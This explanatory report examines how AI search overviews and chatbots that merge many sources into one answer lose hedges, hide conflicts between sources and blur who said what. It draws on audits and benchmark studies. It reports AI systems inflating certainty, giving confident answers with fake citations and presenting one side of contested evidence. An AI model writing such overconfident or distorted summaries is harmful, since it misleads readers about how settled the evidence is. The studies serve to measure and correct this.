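# How Merging Many Sources into One AI Answer Affects Readers' Awareness of Disagreement and Uncertainty

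## How several sources become one answer, and what can be lost

For most of the web's history, search engines answered a question with a ranked list of pages, and the user chose which to read. Many search engines and chatbots now combine information from a set of pages into one continuous text, a merged answer. The most familiar kind is Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary on the search results page. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT also write merged answers when they search the web, as do research agents, programs that may go through dozens of pages before writing a long report.

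When an AI system merges several sources into one answer, it takes over the reader's work of comparing them. Someone with five pages open can see that two contradict the other three, but someone reading a single merged paragraph can see this only if the system includes it. Whether systems include disagreements is a separate question from how leaving them out affects readers' judgement. A text can omit a disagreement without making readers overconfident, and readers can overlook one that the text states explicitly.

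In May, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said that by the company's own count AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, had more than 1 billion. How often a search produces an AI Overview depends heavily on its wording. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those worded as questions. Sports made up half the sample, so the overall rate understates how often AI Overviews appear in searches about health (26.6%) or science (39.9%).

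In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025, 65% came across these summaries at least sometimes. Of those who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Fewer people use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% did so weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. One reason, given by 35%, was that they wanted the chatbot to compile stories from different outlets, which is close to asking for a merged answer.

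### From a question to a paragraph

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, and without the fetching step it can draw only on that training. Google says in its current guide for website owners that its AI search features use this method and that its ordinary ranking systems fetch the documents. A dissenting source can drop out at any stage.

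The system starts by turning the question into searches. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question as one or more narrower queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google's model issues several related queries at once, a technique the company calls query fan-out. Google says that if a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. None of those searches covers leaving the weeds alone, so a gardener's page arguing for that would turn up only by luck. The user's phrasing can also affect the answer. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google warns that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may bring different responses.

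The system keeps some of the ranked pages that the searches return. These pages are the source set, whether or not the finished answer cites them. The set can leave out a minority view that few pages support, and Google acknowledges that where the vast majority of the web favours one view, an AI Mode response may reflect the imbalance. Scrolling down to the ordinary results is an imperfect check, because the AI answer and those results draw on partly different pages. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of results for the same query.

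The model then chooses which passages to use. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* lists three actions a model can take: search the web, open a page, and search within a page. A model that goes straight to a keyword can miss the paragraph near the end where the researchers explain why their result might not hold, and its answer will then use the source without mentioning those doubts.

The model then writes an answer, usually a short one. Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, argue that synthesis always involves selecting some data over other data, so some depth and diversity is inevitably lost. This is true of any summary, including a careful doctor's, so the loss is a fair criticism only when the model chooses badly what to leave out.

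Finally, the system attaches citations. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight per AI Overview, and eleven for health queries. A citation shows that a page contributed to the answer, but not how much. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of AI search, reports that systems cite some sources whose content barely appears in the answer. The links under a paragraph may include a study that contradicts it.

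Checking each sentence of an answer against its links will not reveal which sources the answer left out. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. An answer that drew on three favourable studies and left out two unfavourable ones could score 100% on the same test.

### Three kinds of doubt

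Source conflict exists when two or more sources make claims about the same question that cannot all be accepted as stated. Uncertainty within a source is the doubt that authors express about their own finding, often with a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "suggests" that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. The model's own uncertainty concerns the answer it is writing, and may arise because it found only one weak page or could not tell which of two figures was current.

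An answer can lose any of these and keep the others. For example, "Researchers disagree about X" reports a conflict but drops every hedge, while "X may help" keeps a hedge and hides the conflict. The word "may" is especially ambiguous in a merged answer because a reader cannot tell whether it came from a study or whether the model added it, either to cover a dispute between studies or because it often hedges.

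In a large sample of claims from AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that 1.4% rested on cited pages that contradicted each other. For example, one Overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, as Netflix did, while The Hollywood Reporter gave 2023. The 1.4% is best read as a lower bound because the check covered only cited pages and claims that appeared in the text. It could not detect a dissenting page that the system retrieved but did not cite.

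The model's own uncertainty is the hardest of the three to see from outside. In early 2024, Memon and West asked two AI search tools, Perplexity and Arc Search, about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Both returned a confident account with fake citations. The tools have improved a great deal since, but a year after the test Google still warned that AI Mode might, in rare cases, present inaccurate information confidently.

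### Five invented trials and four losses

Suppose a system retrieves five trials of a food supplement, X. The trials and their numbers are invented. Blood pressure is in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

| Invented trial | Participants' blood pressure | Average fall | The authors' wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, paid for by the seller of X | High | 8 mmHg | "X lowers blood pressure" |
| 120 people | High | 5 mmHg | "X appears to lower blood pressure" |
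| 200 people | High | 2 mmHg | "X may have a small effect" |
| 400 people | High | None | "We found no effect" |
| 600 people | Normal | None | "We found no effect" |

The system writes, "X modestly lowers blood pressure." The sentence is easy to read and remember, and only the two trials that found no effect contradict it outright. But four separate things may have gone wrong as the system produced it.

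One way to lose information is to omit a source. If the system never retrieved the two largest trials, or retrieved them but left them out, the sentence covers results from 360 of the 1,360 people.

The merged sentence also drops the hedges. Two of the three favourable teams wrote "appears to" or "may", but the merged sentence uses an unqualified "lowers", as only the seller's trial did.

What is lost in averaging is harder to notice. The plain mean of the five results is 3 mmHg, which none of the trials recorded. Weighting each trial by its number of participants gives about 1 mmHg, and averaging only the three favourable trials gives 5. The word "modestly" fits all of these numbers. Medical reviewers also average trials, in a meta-analysis, but they state their weights and report how much the results varied. The variation matters here because the larger trials found smaller effects.

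The last thing that can be lost is who said what. A reader would probably discount the 8 mmHg result on learning who paid for it, but cannot do so once the answer has reduced it to an adverb. Memon and West document a real and worse case from November 2023, in which Google's experimental AI search reversed a comparison in an article it cited. It told users that infections were four times as common among women who had ended a pregnancy. The article, in The Texas Tribune, had given that figure for women whose waters broke early and who continued the pregnancy, compared with women who ended it.

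Merging sources does not have to cause these losses. The system could have merged the same findings in fewer than fifty words: "Three trials, each in 40 to 200 people with high blood pressure, recorded average falls of 2 to 8 mmHg, the largest in a trial the seller paid for. Two larger trials recorded no fall, one of them in people whose pressure was normal."

### When a single answer is right

A merged answer should leave out some conflicts between its sources. If an old page gives a museum's former opening hours and a new page gives the current ones, a visitor needs only the current ones. OpenAI warns that search results can be outdated or incorrect and advises users to check when a source was published or updated. A system that checks this well saves users from doing it themselves. The two dates for *Good Grief* may be another conflict to leave out, since a cinema release late in one year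 and a streaming release early in the next would explain both. Source conflicts have several causes, which one scheme in the research sorts into five types, and they do not all call for the same treatment.

Reporting every disagreement can also mislead readers. Google lists "false equivalence" among the known faults of AI Mode, which may appear to equate things that are not equivalent when asked to compare two topics. An answer would have the same fault if it gave one fringe web page as much weight as forty years of trials.

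The supplement trials include both an apparent disagreement and a real one. The 600-person trial does not really contradict the favourable ones, because X might lower high blood pressure without affecting normal pressure, and a good answer could explain this in a clause. The 400-person trial does conflict with them, because it enrolled the same kind of patient and found no effect. The evidence does not resolve this conflict, so a system that presents it as resolved is overstating the evidence.

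### What a reader carries away

Psychologists studied how people read several texts long before machines could merge them. Their central idea is the documents model, which *More Than (Single) Text Comprehension?* (Mahlow, Hahnel and colleagues, 2020) traces to the late 1990s. The model is a reader's mental record of the situation the texts describe and of the sources themselves (author, purpose, date), with links between the two that show which source said what.

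Schoor, Rouet and Britt (2022), in *Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents*, describe different ways readers remember conflicting sources, some less complete than others. In their example, a detective blames a fire on sabotage and a journalist blames it on an electrical malfunction. A reader with a documents model remembers both explanations and who gave each. A reader with a mush model blends the explanations and forgets the sources, and might recall that somebody tampered with the wiring. A third reader remembers each text separately but doesn't connect them. According to Schoor and colleagues, only the documents model lets a reader hold contradictory information coherently without picking a side.

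A reader who sees only "X modestly lowers blood pressure" has little from which to build a documents model. Readers could get the rest from the links, but only if they open them, and Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Schoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Braasch and colleagues in which undergraduates read short news reports. When two sources in a report contradicted each other, the students looked back at the source information more often and later remembered the sources better. Contradictions seem to prompt people to ask who is speaking. If the same holds for merged answers, which that experiment did not test, then an answer that hides a conflict also removes the reader's main reason to check the sources.

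Three outcomes in readers need to be measured separately. One is perceived coherence, which is how far a reader finds that the information fits together into one consistent account. Researchers can measure it with a rating, such as how strongly readers agree that "the information fitted together". A high rating is ambiguous because the reader may have noticed a conflict and made sense of it, or may never have noticed it.

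Conflict awareness is whether a reader notices, remembers or reports that the sources disagree. Researchers can ask readers directly, but the question itself can alert them to the disagreement. Indirect methods avoid this problem. Schoor and colleagues checked readers' essays for explicit discussion of the discrepancy, citations of sources and connecting words such as "however". Mahlow and colleagues point out that essays take long to score and partly test writing skill. A quicker method is to have readers judge statements that combine information from several texts. This measures whether they integrated the content, but not whether they know which source said what.

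Confidence is how sure a reader is of a conclusion, often measured on a scale from 0 to 100. It differs from trust in the system, since a reader can believe a particular answer without trusting the system that gave it. High confidence is fine if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the reader is right. Someone who reports 90% confidence on each of ten questions and gets six right is overconfident. Measuring calibration requires known correct answers, which are available for a film's release date but not for supplement X. When the evidence is still divided, an experiment can show that a merged answer made readers more confident, but not that it made them overconfident.

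## An audit of hedging and source coverage in answers to 11,000 search queries

One way to find out whether merged answers lose their sources' doubt is to count the words that express it. *Answer Bubbles*, by Michelle Huang, Agam Goyal and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, did this for answers to 11,000 search queries. The audit examined only text and involved no readers, so it did not measure perceived coherence, conflict awareness or confidence, and the paper makes no claim about whether users would notice the differences it found.

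The researchers took 1,000 queries on each of 11 topics from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches gathered around 2018. They put each query to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, once without web search and once with it. They used the same instructions both times, except that with web search they told the model it could search. They also ran the queries through Google, saving any AI Overview that appeared, and later through Perplexity running on the model Grok 4.1.

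Google produced an Overview for 57.8% of the queries, ranging from 84% in business to 32% in both technology and travel. The overall rate is far higher than Xu and colleagues recorded for trending searches, probably because 78% of the Natural Questions queries were worded as questions.

### Fewer hedges, but also fewer words of certainty

Huang and colleagues measured wording with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into categories and reports each category's share of a text. Its "tentative" category includes "maybe" and "perhaps", and its "certain" category includes "always" and "never". The method is easy to run and repeat, but crude. It counts a tentative word in "perhaps the best-known bridge in the world" but none in "two trials found an effect and two did not", which is much more informative about the evidence.

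Tentative words made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without search, 1.5% when it answered with search, and 1.0% in AI Overviews.

| System | Words per answer | Tentative words per 1,000 | Certain words per 1,000 | Tentative words for each certain word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without search | 87 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 140 | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Google AI Overviews | 83 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
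| Perplexity | 190 | 22 | Not reported | Not reported |

In their abstract, the authors write that search cut hedging by up to 60% "while preserving confidence language", but their own table contradicts the claim about confidence language. Words expressing certainty fell by 30% when GPT-4o-mini searched and by 50% in AI Overviews, while tentative words fell by 40% and 60%. The authors describe the result more accurately in the body of the paper, as certainty falling more slowly than hedging. The ratio of certain to tentative words rose modestly, from 0.39 without search to 0.49 in both search systems, so tentative words were still about twice as common.

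Much of the fall in GPT-4o-mini's rate of tentative words is due to longer answers. Multiplying the average rate by the average length gives about 2.2 tentative words per answer without search and 2.1 with it, but the answers with search were 60% longer. A word count can't determine whether the extra sentences needed hedges.

The figure for AI Overviews, which the 60% depends on, is less reliable. Huang and colleagues report analysing 33,000 responses, three for each query, but Google produced no Overview for 42% of the queries, and they don't explain how they scored the missing ones. If they counted these as blank texts, every word rate for AI Overviews would be about 42% too low, and several figures fit this explanation. Positive-emotion words are 43% less common in Overviews than in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search, and causal words are 39% less common. The differences are also largest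 in technology and travel, where Google produced the fewest Overviews. In a subsample, the researchers extracted an average of 15.4 separate facts from each Overview, almost as many as the 16.0 from GPT-4o-mini's answers with search. An 83-word text seems too short to hold that many.

Blanks may have lowered the Overviews' rates, but this is only a suspicion, because other figures, such as the one for variety of vocabulary, do not fit it. Correcting for blanks would put the Overviews' rate of tentative words near 17 per 1,000, about 30% below the baseline rather than 60%. The ratio of tentative to certain words would not change, because blanks lower both rates by the same proportion.

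Perplexity's hedging rate was only about 12% below the baseline, and its long answers average around four tentative words each, more than any other system's. Perplexity ran on a different model, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of search itself. Still, the result suggests that a system can search without losing most of its hedges.

### Whether the answers needed those hedges

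Huang and colleagues compared the search systems' answers with those of a model without search, not with the source pages. Their word counts therefore can't support their conclusion that the search systems write in a style "more assertive and less hedged than the underlying sources warrant". Some of the missing hedges may reflect better evidence, since there is less reason to write "probably" when a model has found the answer on a reliable page than when it answers from memory.

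Many of the queries also had simple factual answers. The most common terms were "song" and "sing" in the music set and "locate" in the geography set. An answer to who sang a particular song does not need a hedge. Even in research papers, the need for hedges depends on the subject. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that hedges were nearly universal in most fields but less common in two journals, *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, possibly because formal mathematical results are certain.

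A better test would use questions on which the sources themselves express doubt, and would count hedges in both the sources and the AI answers. The amount of hedging in sources also changes over time. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, compared machine-learning papers from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found 23% less hedging in the later ones. They suspect AI-assisted writing is the cause, though their comparison can't prove it. A faithful summary of the later papers would therefore also sound more confident.

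### How the audit measured source coverage

The audit's other main test measured how evenly an answer draws on the pages it cites. For 100 queries per topic in each system, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini split the answer into single facts. They cut each cited page into passages of about 100 words, and a second model estimated the probability that each passage implied each fact. A page's score for a fact was the highest probability among its passages, and its coverage was the average of those scores across all the facts in the answer.

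The paper describes coverage as the amount of a source's content that reaches the answer, but its calculation measures how much of the answer a source supports. If an answer takes three facts from a long medical review and leaves out the two pages explaining the reviewers' doubts, the review's coverage is still close to 1 because it supports all three facts.

Average coverage was 0.500 for GPT-4o-mini with search, 0.447 for AI Overviews and 0.332 for Perplexity, which also cited the most pages per answer. A system can use all its sources and still have a low average, because an answer that takes a different fact from each of six pages gives every page a low score. If an answer cites three pages that repeat each other, all three get high scores.

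The comparisons between kinds of source are more informative. The table shows how much each kind differs, in percentage points, from the average page cited in the same answer.

| Kind of source | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Government sites | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Social media and forums | Not reported | −22.1 | Too few |
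| Pages with a negative tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| Pages under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |
| Pages over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 | +5.0 |

The effect of page length is largely an artefact of scoring each page by its best-matching passage, because a long page has more passages that could match. In a subsample, averaging over a page's passages reduced the penalty for short pages in AI Overviews from 21.7 points to 1.1.

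The shortfall for forums is the largest in the table. AI Overviews cited Reddit and Quora in 7% to 8% of queries, but those pages supported comparatively little of the text above them. A reader who sees a forum among the links might reasonably assume that its users' experiences shaped the answer. A page would support few of an answer's facts if it disputed the answer or was off topic, and the audit can't separate these two explanations for the low scores.

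Pages that used more causal and certain language also tended to have higher coverage. If systems favour assertive pages, they will omit some doubt when selecting sources, even if the model copies every hedge in the selected passages.

### What "omitted" means in the audit of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues checked claims in AI Overviews against the cited pages and found that 11.0% lacked proper support. The largest group, 7.0% of all claims, consisted of claims that none of the cited pages mentioned, which the study labels "omitted". For example, one Overview stated that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site, but the cited pages named only other sellers.

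In a further 2.7% of claims, a cited page contradicted the Overview. One claim described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The remaining claims were those on which the cited pages conflicted.

The 11.0% is probably too high. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote an Overview and when the researchers saved the page. Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 categories, at 94.8%.

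The audit had no label for claims stated with more certainty than their sources. A claim counted as supported even if the pages backed it only by inference, which was the case for 4.4% of claims. For example, one Overview stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. No page gave an end time for that year, but one gave the time for the 2025 ceremony, and another put the usual length at three and a half hours. The Overview presented a reasonable guess as a scheduled time, and the claim still counted as supported.

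In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose that AI tools for searching the scientific literature should state how much information they left out and how easily a reader could recover it.

### Summaries compared with their own sources

The clearest evidence that language models drop qualifications comes from studies that set a summary beside the text it summarises. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, did this for 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three changes that broaden a finding:

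- A statement about a specific or counted group becomes one about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

These changes widen a claim's scope, which is slightly different from raising its certainty. For example, if a trial enrolled only men over 60, "The drug may help adults" extends the result to a broader group but still contains the hedge "may."

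Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When asked simply to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 summaries with one and LLaMA 3.3 produced 89, but Claude 2 produced only 19. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies often raised the count. ChatGPT-4o's rose to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. On full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's digest.

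Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may have been. They ran their last tests in March 2025, on models that have since been replaced.

Newer models have shown a similar weakness in medical notes. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked, in 1,200 clinical documents, 9,184 phrases that show how sure the writer was, such as "possible pneumonia". They then had three 2025 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, summarise the documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients.

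The summaries mentioned only about half of the marked conditions. When they mentioned one, they kept the original level of certainty 43% to 46% of the time, compared with 34% to 39% for the rewrites for patients. Across both tasks, the models turned about two in five of the retained statements into flat assertions and added doubt to only 1% to 2%. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the success rate for summaries to 56% to 63%.

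These figures include more than hedges, because about a third of the marked phrases were firm negatives such as "no evidence of". The automatic marking was also only 82% accurate when people checked it. Still, the errors were overwhelmingly in one direction. Failure to understand hedges does not fully explain them, because Google's model was right 78% of the time when Du and colleagues asked it to classify such phrases one at a time.

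Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested questions closer to those people ordinarily ask a chatbot. They wrote a short case for each of 59 recommendations in European guidelines on bowel disease and asked GPT-5 what to do. The content was right in 54 answers, but the wording matched the strength of the evidence in only 44. Most of the mismatches involved recommendations that the guideline panels had graded as weak, where GPT-5's wording was suitably cautious in only 5 of 15 cases.

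Here, GPT-5 did better when the researchers told it to consider the strength of each recommendation and word its answer accordingly. The total rose from 44 to 56, but most people asking a medical question would not think to add that instruction.

Hedge counts can also be misleading. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026), a small model summarised the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos, 64 of which contained false or misleading health claims. Tentative and certain words were both rarer in the summaries. Casual hedges such as "kind of" fell from about 46 to 9 per 1,000 words, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" became more common. A second model judged one of the 64 misleading videos to be sound when it read the full transcripts, and 32 when it read the summaries. The summaries had turned rambling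 speech into the formal style of an institution. Whether people would be fooled in the same way is untested.

All of these studies except the GPT-5 test gave the model one text at a time. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), which shares two researchers with *Answer Bubbles*, examined merged answers and compared them with their sources, which *Answer Bubbles* had not done. It studied Reddit Answers, which combines comments from Reddit threads into one reply. On 1,000 requests for advice, the answers were more cautious than the comments they quoted, measured by word choice. Tentative words rose from 4.0% of the text in the comments to 4.7% in the answers, and words expressing certainty fell from 1.5% to 1.3%.

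Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text to 0.06% in the answers. "This might just be me, but it helped" could therefore become "this may help", which keeps the hedge but no longer shows that the claim rests on one person's experience. Reddit Answers also left out most unpopular views when it selected comments, before it wrote the answers. Comments that other users had voted down to zero or below made up 5.1% of those in the threads Goyal and colleagues collected, but only 0.53% of those Reddit Answers selected.

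## What models write when their sources conflict

Judging how a model handles conflicting sources is harder than spotting an omitted hedge by comparing a summary with its source, because the right way to handle a conflict depends on why the sources disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted conflicts by cause in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* and set out a suitable response to each.

The CONFLICTS dataset contains 458 search queries, with an average of 9.2 Google results per query. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled every query separately and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The study examined only text, so it did not measure how coherent readers found the text, whether they noticed conflicts or how confident they were.

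### Five categories and the answer each calls for

| Category | Queries | Example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? One page gives 10 April 1912, another just April 1912. | State the answer plainly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? One page says bus lanes can make it faster, another that US commuters get to work faster by car. | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
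| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? Two pages report benefits, another advises against it. | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the latest figure and, optionally, mention older ones |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives the date of the last episode. | Ignore the wrong page |

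Cattan and colleagues count the 297 queries outside the first category as conflicting. This is a generous count because it includes queries with complementary answers, which are compatible by definition. Only 182 queries, or 40%, have sources that cannot all be right. Neither figure measures how common conflicts are in everyday searches, since the researchers chose queries likely to produce them.

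The annotators separated complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with every source. Google's short extracts were sometimes not enough to tell. For "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A system that read only the extracts might report a dispute that doesn't exist.

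### Accurate sentences in unsuitable answers

Cattan and colleagues gave several models the queries and search results and asked for answers with citations. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, to judge whether each answer suited its category. Its judgements matched human ones in 89 of 100 test cases. When the instructions did not mention conflict, the share of suitable answers ranged from 59.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, where the model reasons before answering.

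In an ordinary accuracy check, the search results supported 96.2% of the factual sentences in the same Gemini answers. But an answer can pass this check and still hide a conflict between its sources. One answer about *Prison Break*, from a model the paper does not name, said that season 5 premiered on 4 April 2017 and was released on 30 May 2017, with a citation for each date. The second date repeats a source's mistake. The model treated the dates as two separate events, so its account was coherent and gave no sign that the pages disagreed.

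The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode differed greatly by category. The table gives the percentage of suitable answers under three conditions.

| Category | No mention of conflict | Model first names the category | Researchers supply the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
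| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

On contested questions, the unsuitable answers gave only one viewpoint or leaned strongly towards one, a fault also found in long AI research reports. Having the model name the category first doubled its success rate. On questions with a single correct answer, the usual error was to express doubt or list several possible answers. Telling models to hedge more would therefore improve answers to contested questions but worsen answers to settled ones.

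Asking models to name the conflict category before answering raised the share of suitable answers by 9 percentage points, averaged over the six models and settings tested, and giving them the correct category raised it by 24. Models gained less when they had to work out the category themselves because they often got it wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering "no conflict" every time would have been right 35% of the time.

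Newer models are only a little better at this. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right category for 70.0% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 61.3%. Letting the newer model think for longer lowered its score to 66.7%.

The answers themselves scored much higher in the rerun. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as both writer and judge, 87.9% of answers were suitable when the instructions did not mention conflict, 91.6% when the model received its own guess at the category, and 95.3% when it received the correct one. On contested questions, 82.4% were suitable when the instructions did not mention conflict, more than double the original 36.2%. Khatri and colleagues used the model without its thinking mode, and Google may have changed the model since 2025, but the researchers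 also acknowledge that their judge was more lenient.

When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, guessing the category no longer helped. It rated 89.7% of those answers suitable, compared with 91.1% when the instructions did not mention conflict. Supplying the correct category helped under both judges. The 36.2% is a poor estimate of how often AI systems hide a debate, because it depends heavily on how strictly the judge defines a neutral answer.

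### Checking each source separately

In September 2025 Perplexity answered "Should we all get vaccinated?" by strongly recommending vaccination for everyone. Some of the pages it had retrieved described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, use this example to introduce a measure designed to catch such answers. It has three steps:

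1. A language model splits the answer into small factual claims.
2. A model compares each claim with every source separately, and labels the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A program counts the claims that have at least one supporting source and at least one contradicting source, then divides by the total number of claims.

In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's six claims are contested in this way, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67, where lower is better. FActScore, a standard factuality measure from 2023, would give the same answer a perfect 1.0 because at least one source supports each claim.

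FActScore does not detect the disagreement because it pools the sources and counts a claim as supported if any page supports it, even if other pages contradict it. An answer could get a full score when one page supports it and nine contradict it.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how lopsided each disagreement is. For each claim, they divide the number of contradicting sources by the number that either support or contradict it, then average the results. Their example scores 0.38. For the invented supplement X, three trials support the sentence "X modestly lowers blood pressure" and two contradict it. The sentence's only claim is contested, so it scores 1, the worst possible, on the first measure and 2/5, or 0.4, on the second. A pooled check would also give it 1, which is a perfect score on that scale.

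The labelling is fairly reliable. In a test on 2,293 cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 93% of the time about whether a claim had conflicting evidence, and it missed about a tenth of the real conflicts. The score can depend on how finely the model splits the answer in the first step. A source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so all five trials support "Three trials found a fall and two did not". If the model splits that sentence in two, some of the trials may contradict each half, and a balanced answer scores badly.

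Liu and colleagues had models write three-paragraph reports from conflicting web pages on 100 contested topics. In the reports by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, 51.3% of the claims were contested. A brief instruction to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered this only to 50.4%, and detailed rules about hedging and attribution lowered it to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules led models to write more sentences like "A reports X" and "B reports Y", each of which counts as taking one side when scored alone. The judges of the CONFLICTS answers read each answer as a whole, so they could give credit for balance.

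The measure is also limited to the pages a system has retrieved. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) addresses retrieval with a fact-checking system that searches for both a claim and its opposite. On biomedical claims checked against PubMed, a database of medical abstracts, adding the search for the opposite claim raised the accuracy of five models by 0.4 to 2.4 points. The system also shows how confident the model is when it uses each source alone, which Biswas and Uzuner say most fact-checking systems do not do.

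### Keeping track of who holds which view

An answer that reports a disagreement should also attribute each view to the right sources. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,814 questions, 57.2% of which had web pages that contradicted each other. One question was whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. One page said yes, because a protein in milk can increase mucus, while two others said no.

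The researchers gave each model five pages per question and told it how many viewpoints to find. It had to group the pages by viewpoint, state each view and list the reasons given for it. Five volunteers did the same for 150 questions. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping pages by viewpoint | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Stating each viewpoint | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
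| Giving the reasons | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

A program scored the last two tasks by keyword, so good paraphrases could lose marks. This may partly explain why even people scored only 0.51 for stating the viewpoints. GPT-4.1 came close to the human score on that task but was well behind at grouping pages. Formatting errors may explain some of that gap, since GPT-4.1 broke the rules for listing pages in about a quarter of its answers. Still, readers need to know which source holds which view to form a documents model, and they can't learn this from a system that mixes it up.

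Yuan and colleagues report that models often reduced several views to one dominant view. GPT-4.1's score for stating viewpoints fell from 0.48 on questions with two viewpoints to 0.32 on questions with four. Both models in the table date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

### How models choose between sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how a source's identity influences which side a model favours when sources conflict. They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers showed each model two tables about the same invented person, place or product, with one detail that differed, and asked which detail was correct. They then repeated the question with an invented source attached to each table. If an answer's probability rose from 50% to 70% with the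 sources added, they counted that as a 20-point preference for the source that gave it.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. This is a serious weakness on the web, where one false story can appear on dozens of sites that copy each other. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

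Neither detail in these tests was more plausible than the other, so the prudent response was to say the question had no answer. When Schuster and colleagues offered that option, most models seldom chose it. OLMo-2 32B gave it an average probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4% when the tables had no sources, but 45.8% when they did.

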